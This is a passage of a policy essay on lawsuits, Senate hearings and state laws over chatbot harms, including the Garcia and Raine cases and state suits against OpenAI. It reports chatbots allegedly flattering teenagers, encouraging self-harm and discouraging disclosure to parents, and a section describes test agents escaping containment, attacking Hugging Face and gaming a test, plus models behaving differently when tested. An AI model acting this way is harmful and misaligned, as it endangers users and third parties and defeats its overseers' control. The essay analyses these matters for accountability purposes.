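She accepted that Character.AI could count as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* reported that AI systems "can, in fact, be considered products under the law". That is accurate, but it omits the limit on claims about expression, which would cause the most trouble at trial. When a chatbot tells a boy it loves him, the message is expression, but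 the company may also have designed the chatbot to send it.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, thought Conway had passed over the constitutional question too quickly. FIRE points out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the First Amendment has blocked similar lawsuits against other media for decades. It considers a language model a tool for expression like any other, and it supported the company's request for an immediate appeal.

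FIRE is right that if any conversation about despair might lead to a lawsuit, companies may make their chatbots refuse to discuss it, which would shut out novelists as well as people who badly need to talk. But unlike a novel, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot responds to one person and can change course based on what that person has just told it. That makes it more like an adviser than a book, and courts already hold advisers responsible for some of what they say.

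No appeal court has chosen between these views in Garcia's case. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. By then Character.AI had stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats. With the settlement, the public lost its best chance to learn from the company's records why it had built the characters as it did.

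### Raine v. OpenAI

Unlike Character.AI's companion chatbots, ChatGPT is a general assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using it regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide the following April. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, drafted by the law firm Edelson, the Raines blame five features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, an insistence on keeping conversations going, and availability at any hour. They allege that OpenAI designed these features to make people dependent, because emotional reliance would help it dominate the market. The Raines would have to prove these allegations at trial.

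The Center for Humane Technology also advised the lawyers on launching this case. In its *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI, it says it supplied "vital messaging" on sycophancy, memory, multi-turn engagement, anthropomorphic design and the race for market dominance. The first four match features in the complaint, and the fifth matches the alleged motive. The Center may have given the lawyers this account or helped them to publicise their own. Either way, the Center and the law firm described the chatbot in almost the same terms, many of which came from the fight over social media feeds.

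The complaint's most specific allegation is that OpenAI changed its instructions to ChatGPT about self-harm. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss the subject, according to the complaint. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI told it to give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. Adam went from sending a few dozen messages a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

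The lawyers treat these changes as proof that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. But a company might also tell a chatbot to stay in the conversation because turning away someone in distress would be cruel and perhaps dangerous. In the same instructions, OpenAI told ChatGPT not to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could have meant to help and still written a rule that failed terribly in a long conversation with a boy who was getting worse. Internal messages about why staff changed the rule would be much better evidence of motive than the rule itself.

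The most notorious case of sycophancy, an update that OpenAI had to withdraw, also cannot explain Adam's death because it came out about two weeks after he died. The Raines' case depends on how GPT-4o behaved before that update.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats "shows that his death, while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's two main points, that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the product.

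The hundred referrals matter, but they don't address the whole complaint. The Raines allege that in other messages ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family see how ill he was, and presented itself as the one who really knew him. If a jury believes that, it will have to decide how much good the referrals could have done. Misuse is also a hard defence to make when the user was 16 and OpenAI offered the product to teenagers.

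On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to combine the Raines' lawsuit with about a dozen others under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and adds that Murphy paused them until a trial judge could take over. In October, lawyers were still preparing to add more cases.

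### Proving what a chatbot caused

In K.G.M.'s case, the companies said that nobody could separate the effect of social media from everything else that had gone wrong in her life. OpenAI makes much the same argument about Adam Raine, and it is a serious one. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users (0.15%) discussed suicide with ChatGPT each week in October 2025. Among so many people, some would die soon after a conversation even if the chatbot had no effect, so a death that follows a chat doesn't by itself show that the chat contributed to it.

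Lawyers have to prove that a feature can cause a kind of harm, which an expert can testify to, as one did about autoplay and endless scroll in Los Angeles. They must also convince the jury that the feature caused that harm to a particular person. The month-long experiments with chatbots offer little help with either, because they were far too small to detect rare deaths.

Chatbot cases have one advantage over cases about feeds, because jurors can read the whole conversation rather than just a record of what a person watched. In Adam's case, they will be able to read what he wrote, what ChatGPT replied and what he did next. They still won't know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they will have much more evidence than K.G.M.'s jury did.

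Even a clear win for the Raines might not prove the engagement argument right. Under strict liability, they need to show that the design was defective and contributed to their son's death. They don't need to show that OpenAI chose it to keep people talking. If the model became sycophantic because OpenAI rewarded responses that users approved of, the product could be just as dangerous, and the company just as liable, even if no one was trying to increase engagement.

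### From teenagers to everyone else

Later private lawsuits rely less on the victims' youth. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a court motion that covers eight of them. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Social media lawyers built their case around children, whose brains are still developing and who cannot easily consent to the risks. Lawyers in the chatbot cases now have to persuade juries that a chatbot can overpower an adult's judgement too.

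The same people keep appearing in these debates. In June 2026 Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center, with the law firm Susman Godfrey, sued OpenAI over the death of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. Their *Complaint* accuses the company of building GPT-4o "to keep users talking". It concedes that ChatGPT responded appropriately when she mentioned suicide in 2024, and blames later updates for the change. To show that OpenAI neglected safety, the lawyers quote a warning from Jan Leike, who had helped to lead the company's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was worried about far more than engagement, but his warning about haste was useful both to critics of addictive design and to people worried about advanced AI.

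Other plaintiffs have moved further from addictive design. In April 2026 a woman who said that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her won a temporary order that kept his account locked. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT gave her a plan for coming off the medicine that was keeping her alive. Both claims are closer to ordinary complaints about a dangerous product or bad medical advice, and neither depends on anyone spending too long on a screen.

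In one week of October 2026, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, and another group of lawyers proposed a class action over children's data. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a dozen earlier complaints from Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel alone. Eight states also sued OpenAI that week. Many of their charges were ones they had recently settled with Meta, and some concerned AI agents that had acted against their users' wishes.

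## How did state lawsuits over chatbots come to include out-of-control AI agents?

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. California sued on 16 November over OpenAI's own experiments, in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test and attacked another company. Both states relied on laws, written without AI in mind, that forbid businesses to mislead or endanger the public.

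State lawyers had been preparing for some time to use those laws. In February 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General published an analysis that named consumer-protection and privacy laws as the main tools for dealing with AI products, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presented an earlier suit by Kentucky as a template for other states. This preparation had little to do with agents that escape from tests.

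### Florida's case against ChatGPT

The first page of Florida's lawsuit includes a screenshot of OpenAI's claim that it built ChatGPT "with safety in mind". Lawyers for the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, added a footnote that reads "Not so", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

In its *Complaint*, Florida alleges that "minors have become addicted to a tool that feigns human compassion" so that OpenAI can collect their data. It blames much of this on ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and switched on by default. Florida argues that ChatGPT could simulate a personal bond by recalling what people had confided, and draw them "further and further into engagement".

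Florida says OpenAI wanted conversations to train its models on and a higher market value, and it describes an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". It hardly mentions advertising as a motive. The motives it gives resemble the cycle of users, investors and training data that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin described in 2025. From the start, then, the states presented the race to build advanced AI as a reason for OpenAI to neglect its users.

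Florida brought ten counts against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among them. A public nuisance is a condition that interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as the right to use a river, and a state can ask a court to end it.

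The addiction claim will be hard to prove, and the month-long trials of chatbots involved only adults. But Florida can win on deception without proving addiction if it shows that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while hiding what it knew about the dangers.

Florida's requests in June matched this complaint. The state asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting children's data without their parents' consent. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy group EPIC, lists five requests, none of which concerned models that OpenAI had not yet built.

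### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its most advanced models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attempting dangerous attacks, which made some sense for a hacking test as long as the agents could not get out. But they did, and over about two and a half days hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

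The agents were looking for the answers to the test. They had found a way to score well that their developers did not want, like the program that circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing its boat race. This is misalignment, and it went further than anything in a social media feed because OpenAI's staff could not correct agents they did not know had escaped.

On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They accused OpenAI of having "unleashed an experimental artificial intelligence model" and run it "without reasonable controls or oversight". They told him to preserve 11 kinds of records and protect any whistleblowers. They also asked OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

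The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, the same kind of law used in the chatbot lawsuits, although their letter doesn't mention children, addiction or flattery. They did not explain which consumers OpenAI had misled, and the victim they discussed was another AI company. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania attorney general's press office made the incident sound more like an ordinary consumer case than it was by writing that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, as if the company had put it on sale.

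Florida had signed the letter, and eight weeks later it brought the two complaints together. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the judge in the ChatGPT case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight (Novak Jones, 2026, *Florida asks court to bar OpenAI from developing new models*). The temporary injunction he sought would apply while the case continued and would also keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). He argued that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

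Florida was now using a lawsuit about children's use of a chatbot to seek control over models that no child had used. Its request to keep minors off ChatGPT follows from what it alleged in June, but its request about new models also depends on the argument that a company careless with its customers will be careless with its experiments. The July incident gives that argument some support, though a judge could still ask why it belongs in a case about ChatGPT.

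### Eight states and one argument

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They used the consumer-protection approach that had led to Meta's settlement in August. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, uses Arizona's counts as a guide to the suits that rest entirely on consumer law. In short, Arizona alleges that OpenAI:

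1. made false statements about safety, human oversight and whether ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers
2. hid its use of humanlike behaviour and sycophancy to make users dependent
3. sold a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks
4. offered medical, legal and accounting advice that was unlicensed and often wrong
5. failed to secure its testing environments, which led to hacking by rogue AI that it concealed from consumers

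Arizona bases its second and third counts on the engagement argument. The fifth is about loss of control, but Arizona treats it as one more thing OpenAI misled its customers about.

Idaho made the largest claim, writing that OpenAI's revenues had brought the public "lost loved ones, disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Critics of social media had argued that companies' incentives led them to design harmful products, and Idaho extended that argument to the possible collapse of civilisation.

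The evidence for Idaho's three harms is very uneven. Families have chat logs, though they still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to a death. Hugging Face has a record of the attack. The collapse of civilisation is a forecast, and nothing that happened in July shows how likely it is.

The legal connection between chatbots and agents is OpenAI's claim that it tests its products properly. The states say the company led people to believe that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety while it undermined safety for profit. An experiment that gets out of control is therefore evidence about ChatGPT, because it suggests that OpenAI's testing was worse than it led customers to believe.

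Zweifel-Keegan thinks the attorneys general also had a simpler reason to include the agents, which was the opportunity to put a variety of worries into each suit. The timing supports him. All of the eight states except Arizona and West Virginia had signed the August letter. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa, which led that letter, brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of agents. They also found that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical, so the eight states that endorsed this argument did not arrive at it independently.

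Arizona's charge of concealment looks weak for the July incident, because OpenAI had published its own account of it by August, when the attorneys general quoted that account in a letter to Altman. The charge may be stronger for other incidents, if OpenAI knew of them and did not disclose them.

### The request about self-improving models

In public, the attorneys general talked about children. Bird and three colleagues announced their suits together at the Iowa Capitol. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) does not mention AI agents in its account. Bird accused OpenAI of treating Iowa's children as "lab rats" while it competed for users and first place. She quoted Altman's remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. West Virginia's JB McCuskey said the suits were not meant to hold the technology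 back.

Yet the states are also asking for orders that would forbid OpenAI to build self-improving models unless it can "ensure" that these are aligned with human values, according to a Reuters report quoted in the newsletter Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Such a ban would hold the company back a good deal. A model that improves itself helps to build its own successor, and people who fear misalignment worry that a flaw could pass from one generation to the next faster than any human could check.

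Other reports broadly agree that the request was made but differ on the details. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) attributes it to only some of the suits. Zweifel-Keegan describes a different demand, for injunctions that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards.

A judge can check whether OpenAI has hired independent monitors or cut its test computers off from the internet, but not whether a model is aligned with human values, because researchers have no agreed test and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. If a court took "ensure" literally, OpenAI could probably never comply, and the order would amount to a ban on self-improving models. Some campaigners would welcome a ban, but it would be a strange result for a lawsuit that its sponsors presented as a way to protect children from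 a chatbot.

### Who sued, and what OpenAI replied

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, as were all fifteen who signed the August letter. The eighth, Arizona's Kris Mayes, is a Democrat, so Bird's description of the group as bipartisan is technically correct. Zweifel-Keegan sees the suits as part of a trend of Republican attorneys general suing technology companies, especially over children.

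Democrats share the concern. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat. Platformer also reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI over safety and privacy, and a group that large must include both parties. But the two parties have mostly sued separately, whereas 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

OpenAI's reply in October was mostly about children. It said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide and sexual conversation. When Florida sued in June, the company had also cited a tool that estimates users' ages and gives a more protective version to anyone whose age is in doubt.

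The Associated Press notes that everything the states allege may have happened before ChatGPT for Teens existed. That could help OpenAI resist an order to change its product, but it does not rebut the charge that its earlier promises were false. Shortly before the suits, Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections don't work as intended and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off the chatbot until they do.

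On the agents, OpenAI said it was reviewing what it called "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. Platformer expects the company to argue in court, as Meta did, that the people who were harmed were already in crisis and that the First Amendment protects its product's output. The First Amendment defence is serious for a chatbot's conversation with a lonely teenager, and it was the hardest problem in the Character.AI case. It helps a company much less when its agents have broken into somebody else's computers, so on this point the states' case about agents is easier than their case about chatbots.

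### California sets aside the rogue machine

California sued OpenAI four days after four nonprofits sued five AI companies under the same state law, citing the same July incident, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The state's two main charges are that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety and that it developed models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

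California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with the agents and does not mention children or addiction in its first pages. Bonta's lawyers do not attribute the July attack to a machine with a will of its own. They write that press reports and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" had evoked "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok", and they call the attack "entirely foreseeable".

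The lawyers argue that OpenAI should have expected an attack, given what it knew and did. In their account, OpenAI knew that its models could find weaknesses in computer networks and that they behaved unpredictably. It removed their safeguards for the experiments, while assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The test environment was flawed, and in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

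This reasoning is typical of a negligence case, although California relies on its unfair competition law and public nuisance. Neither claim requires the state to show that an OpenAI customer lost money.

However, the lawyers' case relies on some of the science fiction. They say the models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks". If models only did what their developers intended, OpenAI would have had no reason to confine them. The lawyers also quote a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". They accept the central premise of the misalignment argument but reject it as an excuse for OpenAI.

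That refusal is sensible, because a company that speaks of misaligned models or rogue agents makes the software sound like the culprit. Critics of social media had made a similar point when they said that the company, rather than its ranking formula, was misaligned. California blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". That charge doesn't depend on how long anyone spends talking to a chatbot, so California adopted the critics' suspicion of incentives without their theory of engagement.

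California's most striking evidence is OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is compatible with the company's statement that it had found nothing close to the July incident, because the count does not show how serious each case was. An agent that views an off-limits page might count the same as one that attacks a database. California says it cannot tell how bad the cases were because OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

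### From a model's goals to a company's promises

People who fear misalignment want to know what an agent is trying to do and whether it would harm people if it got the chance, which nobody can yet reliably answer. Under consumer law, the questions are instead what OpenAI told the public about its tests, whether that was true, what its staff knew, and what precautions a careful company would have taken. A jury can answer these from emails, test logs and testimony, without deciding whether a program can have goals at all.

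This puts people who disagree about AI on the same side. A juror who thinks talk of civilisational collapse is absurd can still find that OpenAI promised a secure test and didn't run one. States can also act immediately, because the laws already exist and their attorneys general have the power to demand documents. California learned of the 80 losses of control because it asked about them. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* notes that Europe has tried to govern AI through legislation while America increasingly does so through the courts, and these powers are a large part of the reason.

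But a deception claim depends on what a company has told the public. Suppose two companies run the same dangerous experiment. The first has said that its tests are secure, and the second has warned that an agent might escape. If an agent escapes, only the first company has deceived people, though the danger was the same. A ruling based only on deception could lead companies to say less about their precautions instead of improving them. Claims of unfairness and public nuisance reduce this problem because they concern the danger itself, but courts have little experience applying them to AI experiments.

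It is also not obvious that many people relied on these promises. A parent may well choose ChatGPT because OpenAI calls it suitable for teenagers. But few people who ask it for a recipe have read OpenAI's assurances about its test environments, and fewer still would have chosen another chatbot if those assurances had been weaker.

Foreseeability is a more serious limit. California has a strong case because OpenAI had plenty of warning, and after the July attack other companies will find it harder to claim they were surprised. Courts can raise the standard of care this way after each accident. But the misalignment argument is about a system that passes every test and then does something that careful people did not foresee. A company could take every precaution a court would consider reasonable and still build such a system. If people permanently lost control of it, there would be no later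 case in which courts could apply a higher standard.

The remedy may also apply only to testing. OpenAI could resolve most of California's complaint by building a stronger test environment and monitoring it around the clock, but its models could remain just as prone to cheat. Better containment is worth having and may be the most valuable thing a court could order quickly. But customers will eventually run similar agents on ordinary computers, without a test environment to contain them.

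A lawsuit also binds only the company that loses it. OpenAI said in October that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". Kris Kobach of Kansas, speaking beside Bird at the Iowa Capitol, said it would be "foolish" to wait for such rules from Washington. By his count, members of Congress had introduced more than 150 bills, most of which had not even received a committee vote.

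## What did hearings and new laws take from the social media fight?

Senators had promised to avoid the delay that Kobach was complaining about. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT appeared, Richard Blumenthal opened a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing by admitting that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media". He said it had an obligation to do better with AI. Dick Durbin, Chris Coons and one witness made the same comparison. They mostly talked about how slowly Congress had acted, and hardly anyone suggested that chatbots might hook people as feeds had. That idea dominated a second hearing in September 2025, and state legislators have since put parts of it into law.

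### Executives in 2023

The witnesses in 2023 were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies. In the transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), senators asked mostly about faked voices, false election information, lost jobs, copyright and local news. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then added that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

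Children came up only briefly at the hearing. Marcus mentioned a chatbot that had helped a supposed 13-year-old girl deceive her parents so she could travel with a 31-year-old man. This sounds like Aza Raskin's test of Snapchat's My AI, so the example probably came from "The AI Dilemma". Marcus used it to show that companies were rushing products out.

Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, came closest to making the engagement argument. He said companies already fight for clicks, and AI that knew each person intimately could end up "supercharging that war for attention". Altman agreed that this was a concern, but said OpenAI had no advertising business and wasn't trying to make people use its products more. He said he would even like them to use ChatGPT less, because the company was short of chips. That shortage was never much of a guarantee, and OpenAI now sells ads in ChatGPT.

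When Amy Klobuchar later asked Altman about false polling information, he told her that "this is not social media". He meant that people use ChatGPT alone, so a falsehood it writes still has to spread through other sites. That is a fair point about election rumours, but it leaves out harm to the person using ChatGPT.

The proposed remedies also had little to do with engagement. Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable models, along with independent audits and safety tests, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape. That test would not show whether a chatbot flattered lonely teenagers for hours a day. Marcus wanted a review before release, like the one for new drugs. Montgomery preferred rules for particular risky uses and saw no need for a new agency.

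### Parents in 2025

On 16 September 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing of a different Judiciary subcommittee. Three of the five witnesses were parents: Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother from Texas who testified as Jane Doe. The others were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. No company sent a representative, though Hawley said he had asked Mark Zuckerberg to come or send one.

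At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Hawley said companies were harming children for one reason, "profit". A week earlier, Meta whistleblowers had told the subcommittee that the company pursued engagement because it leads to profit, and Hawley applied their account to chatbots. Blumenthal compared AI to a car with defective brakes, which is also how lawyers present a design-defect claim. Prinstein had warned the same committee about social media in 2023. He now said the problem with both technologies lay in functions that keep people engaged, and told Klobuchar, "It's not the content." His examples included notifications and programming that makes a chatbot seem human.

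Much of the parents' evidence, however, concerned what the chatbots said. Hawley displayed messages in which a Character.AI chatbot told Jane Doe's son that it had cut itself and that this had felt good. It also discouraged him from showing his parents his scars. The boy was by then in residential treatment. Prinstein himself suggested that a chatbot might learn to write such things from its training data, which includes websites that encourage self-harm. A chatbot could have that fault even if the company that built it wasn't trying to keep anyone online.

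Three families are too few to show how common such cases are. Torney offered broader evidence from tests that Common Sense Media had run with Stanford Medicine, in which testers posed as 14-year-olds. Even when the testers made obvious references to suicide, only about one conversation in five with Meta's chatbot led to appropriate help. That is good evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't show why Meta left them weak.

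### What Garcia asked for

Garcia made the engagement argument more directly than anyone else that day. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she wrote that AI companies and investors had known for years that "capturing our children's emotional dependence means market dominance". She listed five features that she said were meant to hook children, including humanlike mannerisms and heightened sycophancy.

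The Raines had listed the same five features in their case against OpenAI, which makes a different product. The Center for Humane Technology had advised the lawyers in both cases, so the two lists were probably not compiled independently, though they could still be accurate.

Garcia's evidence about motive is mainly remarks by Noam Shazeer, a Character.AI founder. He said he wanted to build the product and launch it "as fast as we can", which is good evidence of haste. He also said it was meant to "replace your mom" rather than Google. In her written statement, Garcia said he had "bragged" about this, while at the hearing she said he had "joked". Neither remark shows what investors believed about emotional dependence. The company's internal records might have, but Character.AI had claimed that even her son's last messages were trade secrets.

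Garcia asked Congress to do six things:

- protect state product-liability and consumer-protection law, so that families can hold companies and investors responsible
- stop chatbots from engaging children with romantic or sensual material
- require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols
- give parents access to their children's data
- make clear that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI
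- keep investigating the industry's business practices and incentives

The first and fifth requests would remove obstacles that families face in court. None of the requests would limit how long a child can use a chatbot or forbid a company to train it for engagement. Garcia went further when she answered a senator's question, saying that nobody under 18 should have access to chatbots. Raine wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. He thought parental controls were the bare minimum, because he wouldn't want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way it had talked to his son.

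### Inquiries and bills in Washington

Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they handle the risks of chatbots to children. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025), the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the questions, begins with how companies "monetize user engagement". The FTC also asked how they approve characters and test for harm before and after release.

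The FTC asked for much of the evidence that outside researchers lack, but its orders do not accuse any company of breaking the law or require it to change a product. Such studies can also take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require every chatbot to check its users' ages, and allow prosecutors to charge companies whose chatbots sexually exploit children or urge them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0, according to Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. According to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the vote took place on 30 April, and parents of children who had died or harmed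 themselves watched it.

The bill then needed a vote of the full Senate. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that another Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots in August. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless". At the end of October, more than three years after Blumenthal warned about repeating the failure on social media, states were still acting "in lieu of federal action", as LaCasse puts it in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

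### What the states passed

California moved sooner, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if users might otherwise be misled, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. When a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the company must take steps to keep sexual material out of the conversation. An early draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards, the slot-machine technique Tristan Harris described in 2013, but legislators removed that clause.

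Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same day. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that the bill would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. Common Sense Media, which had backed the bill, then proposed a California ballot measure with similar rules. OpenAI proposed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two combined their proposals.

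The California legislature then passed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, which Newsom signed in September 2026. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and makes companies alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law.

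Companies have been trying to shape these rules, though OpenAI's support does not show that the law is weak. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their main products. Some exemptions are sensible, since an airline's booking assistant has little need for a policy on romantic conversations. But if legislators define "companion" by how a company markets its chatbot, a general assistant such as ChatGPT could escape the rules even when a teenager confides in it every night.

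By August 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with funding from technology companies, had counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills (Ambrose, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026). Far fewer have become law. Three lawyers found laws on companion chatbots in twelve states (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

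New York has since added a second law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, presenting it as an extension of the state's law on addictive feeds. From 1 January, it will bar companion chatbots from using twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature with minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. Companies could pay up to $25,000 for each violation.

### Borrowed rules and new ones

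Some of these rules closely follow laws and proposals about social media. On the day he signed SB 1119, Newsom also signed a law requiring social media companies to either stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or bar those users from their platforms. Other rules cover things a feed cannot do, such as pretending to be a therapist.

| Provision | Where it appears | Mainly from |
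|---|---|---|
| Age checks | GUARD Act, Colorado, Georgia, New York's 2026 law | Social media |
| Time reminders or limits | California's SB 243 and SB 1119 | Social media |
| Limits on rewards and similar features for minors | Most of the twelve states | Social media |
| Parental controls | Most of the twelve states | Social media |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | All twelve states, GUARD Act | Chatbots |
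| Crisis protocols | All twelve states | Chatbots |
| Restrictions on sexual or romantic role play with minors | Most of the twelve states, GUARD Act | Chatbots |
| Bans on posing as a licensed professional | Several states | Chatbots |

The rules written for chatbots are more widespread. All twelve states require disclosure and crisis protocols, but among the laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, only Colorado's and Georgia's require companies to estimate users' ages.

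These rules are common, but they may not be effective. Disclosure helps someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person, but interviews with regular users have shown that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. Crisis protocols can also fail. At the 2025 hearing, Klobuchar pointed out that ChatGPT had repeatedly given Adam Raine a suicide hotline. His father says it then kept encouraging him.

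A law that only required a referral would not have addressed that failure. Oregon's law comes closer because it requires a company to use clinical expertise to decide how its chatbot responds when someone keeps talking about suicide after seeing the hotline. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to plan for repeated or severe warning signs.

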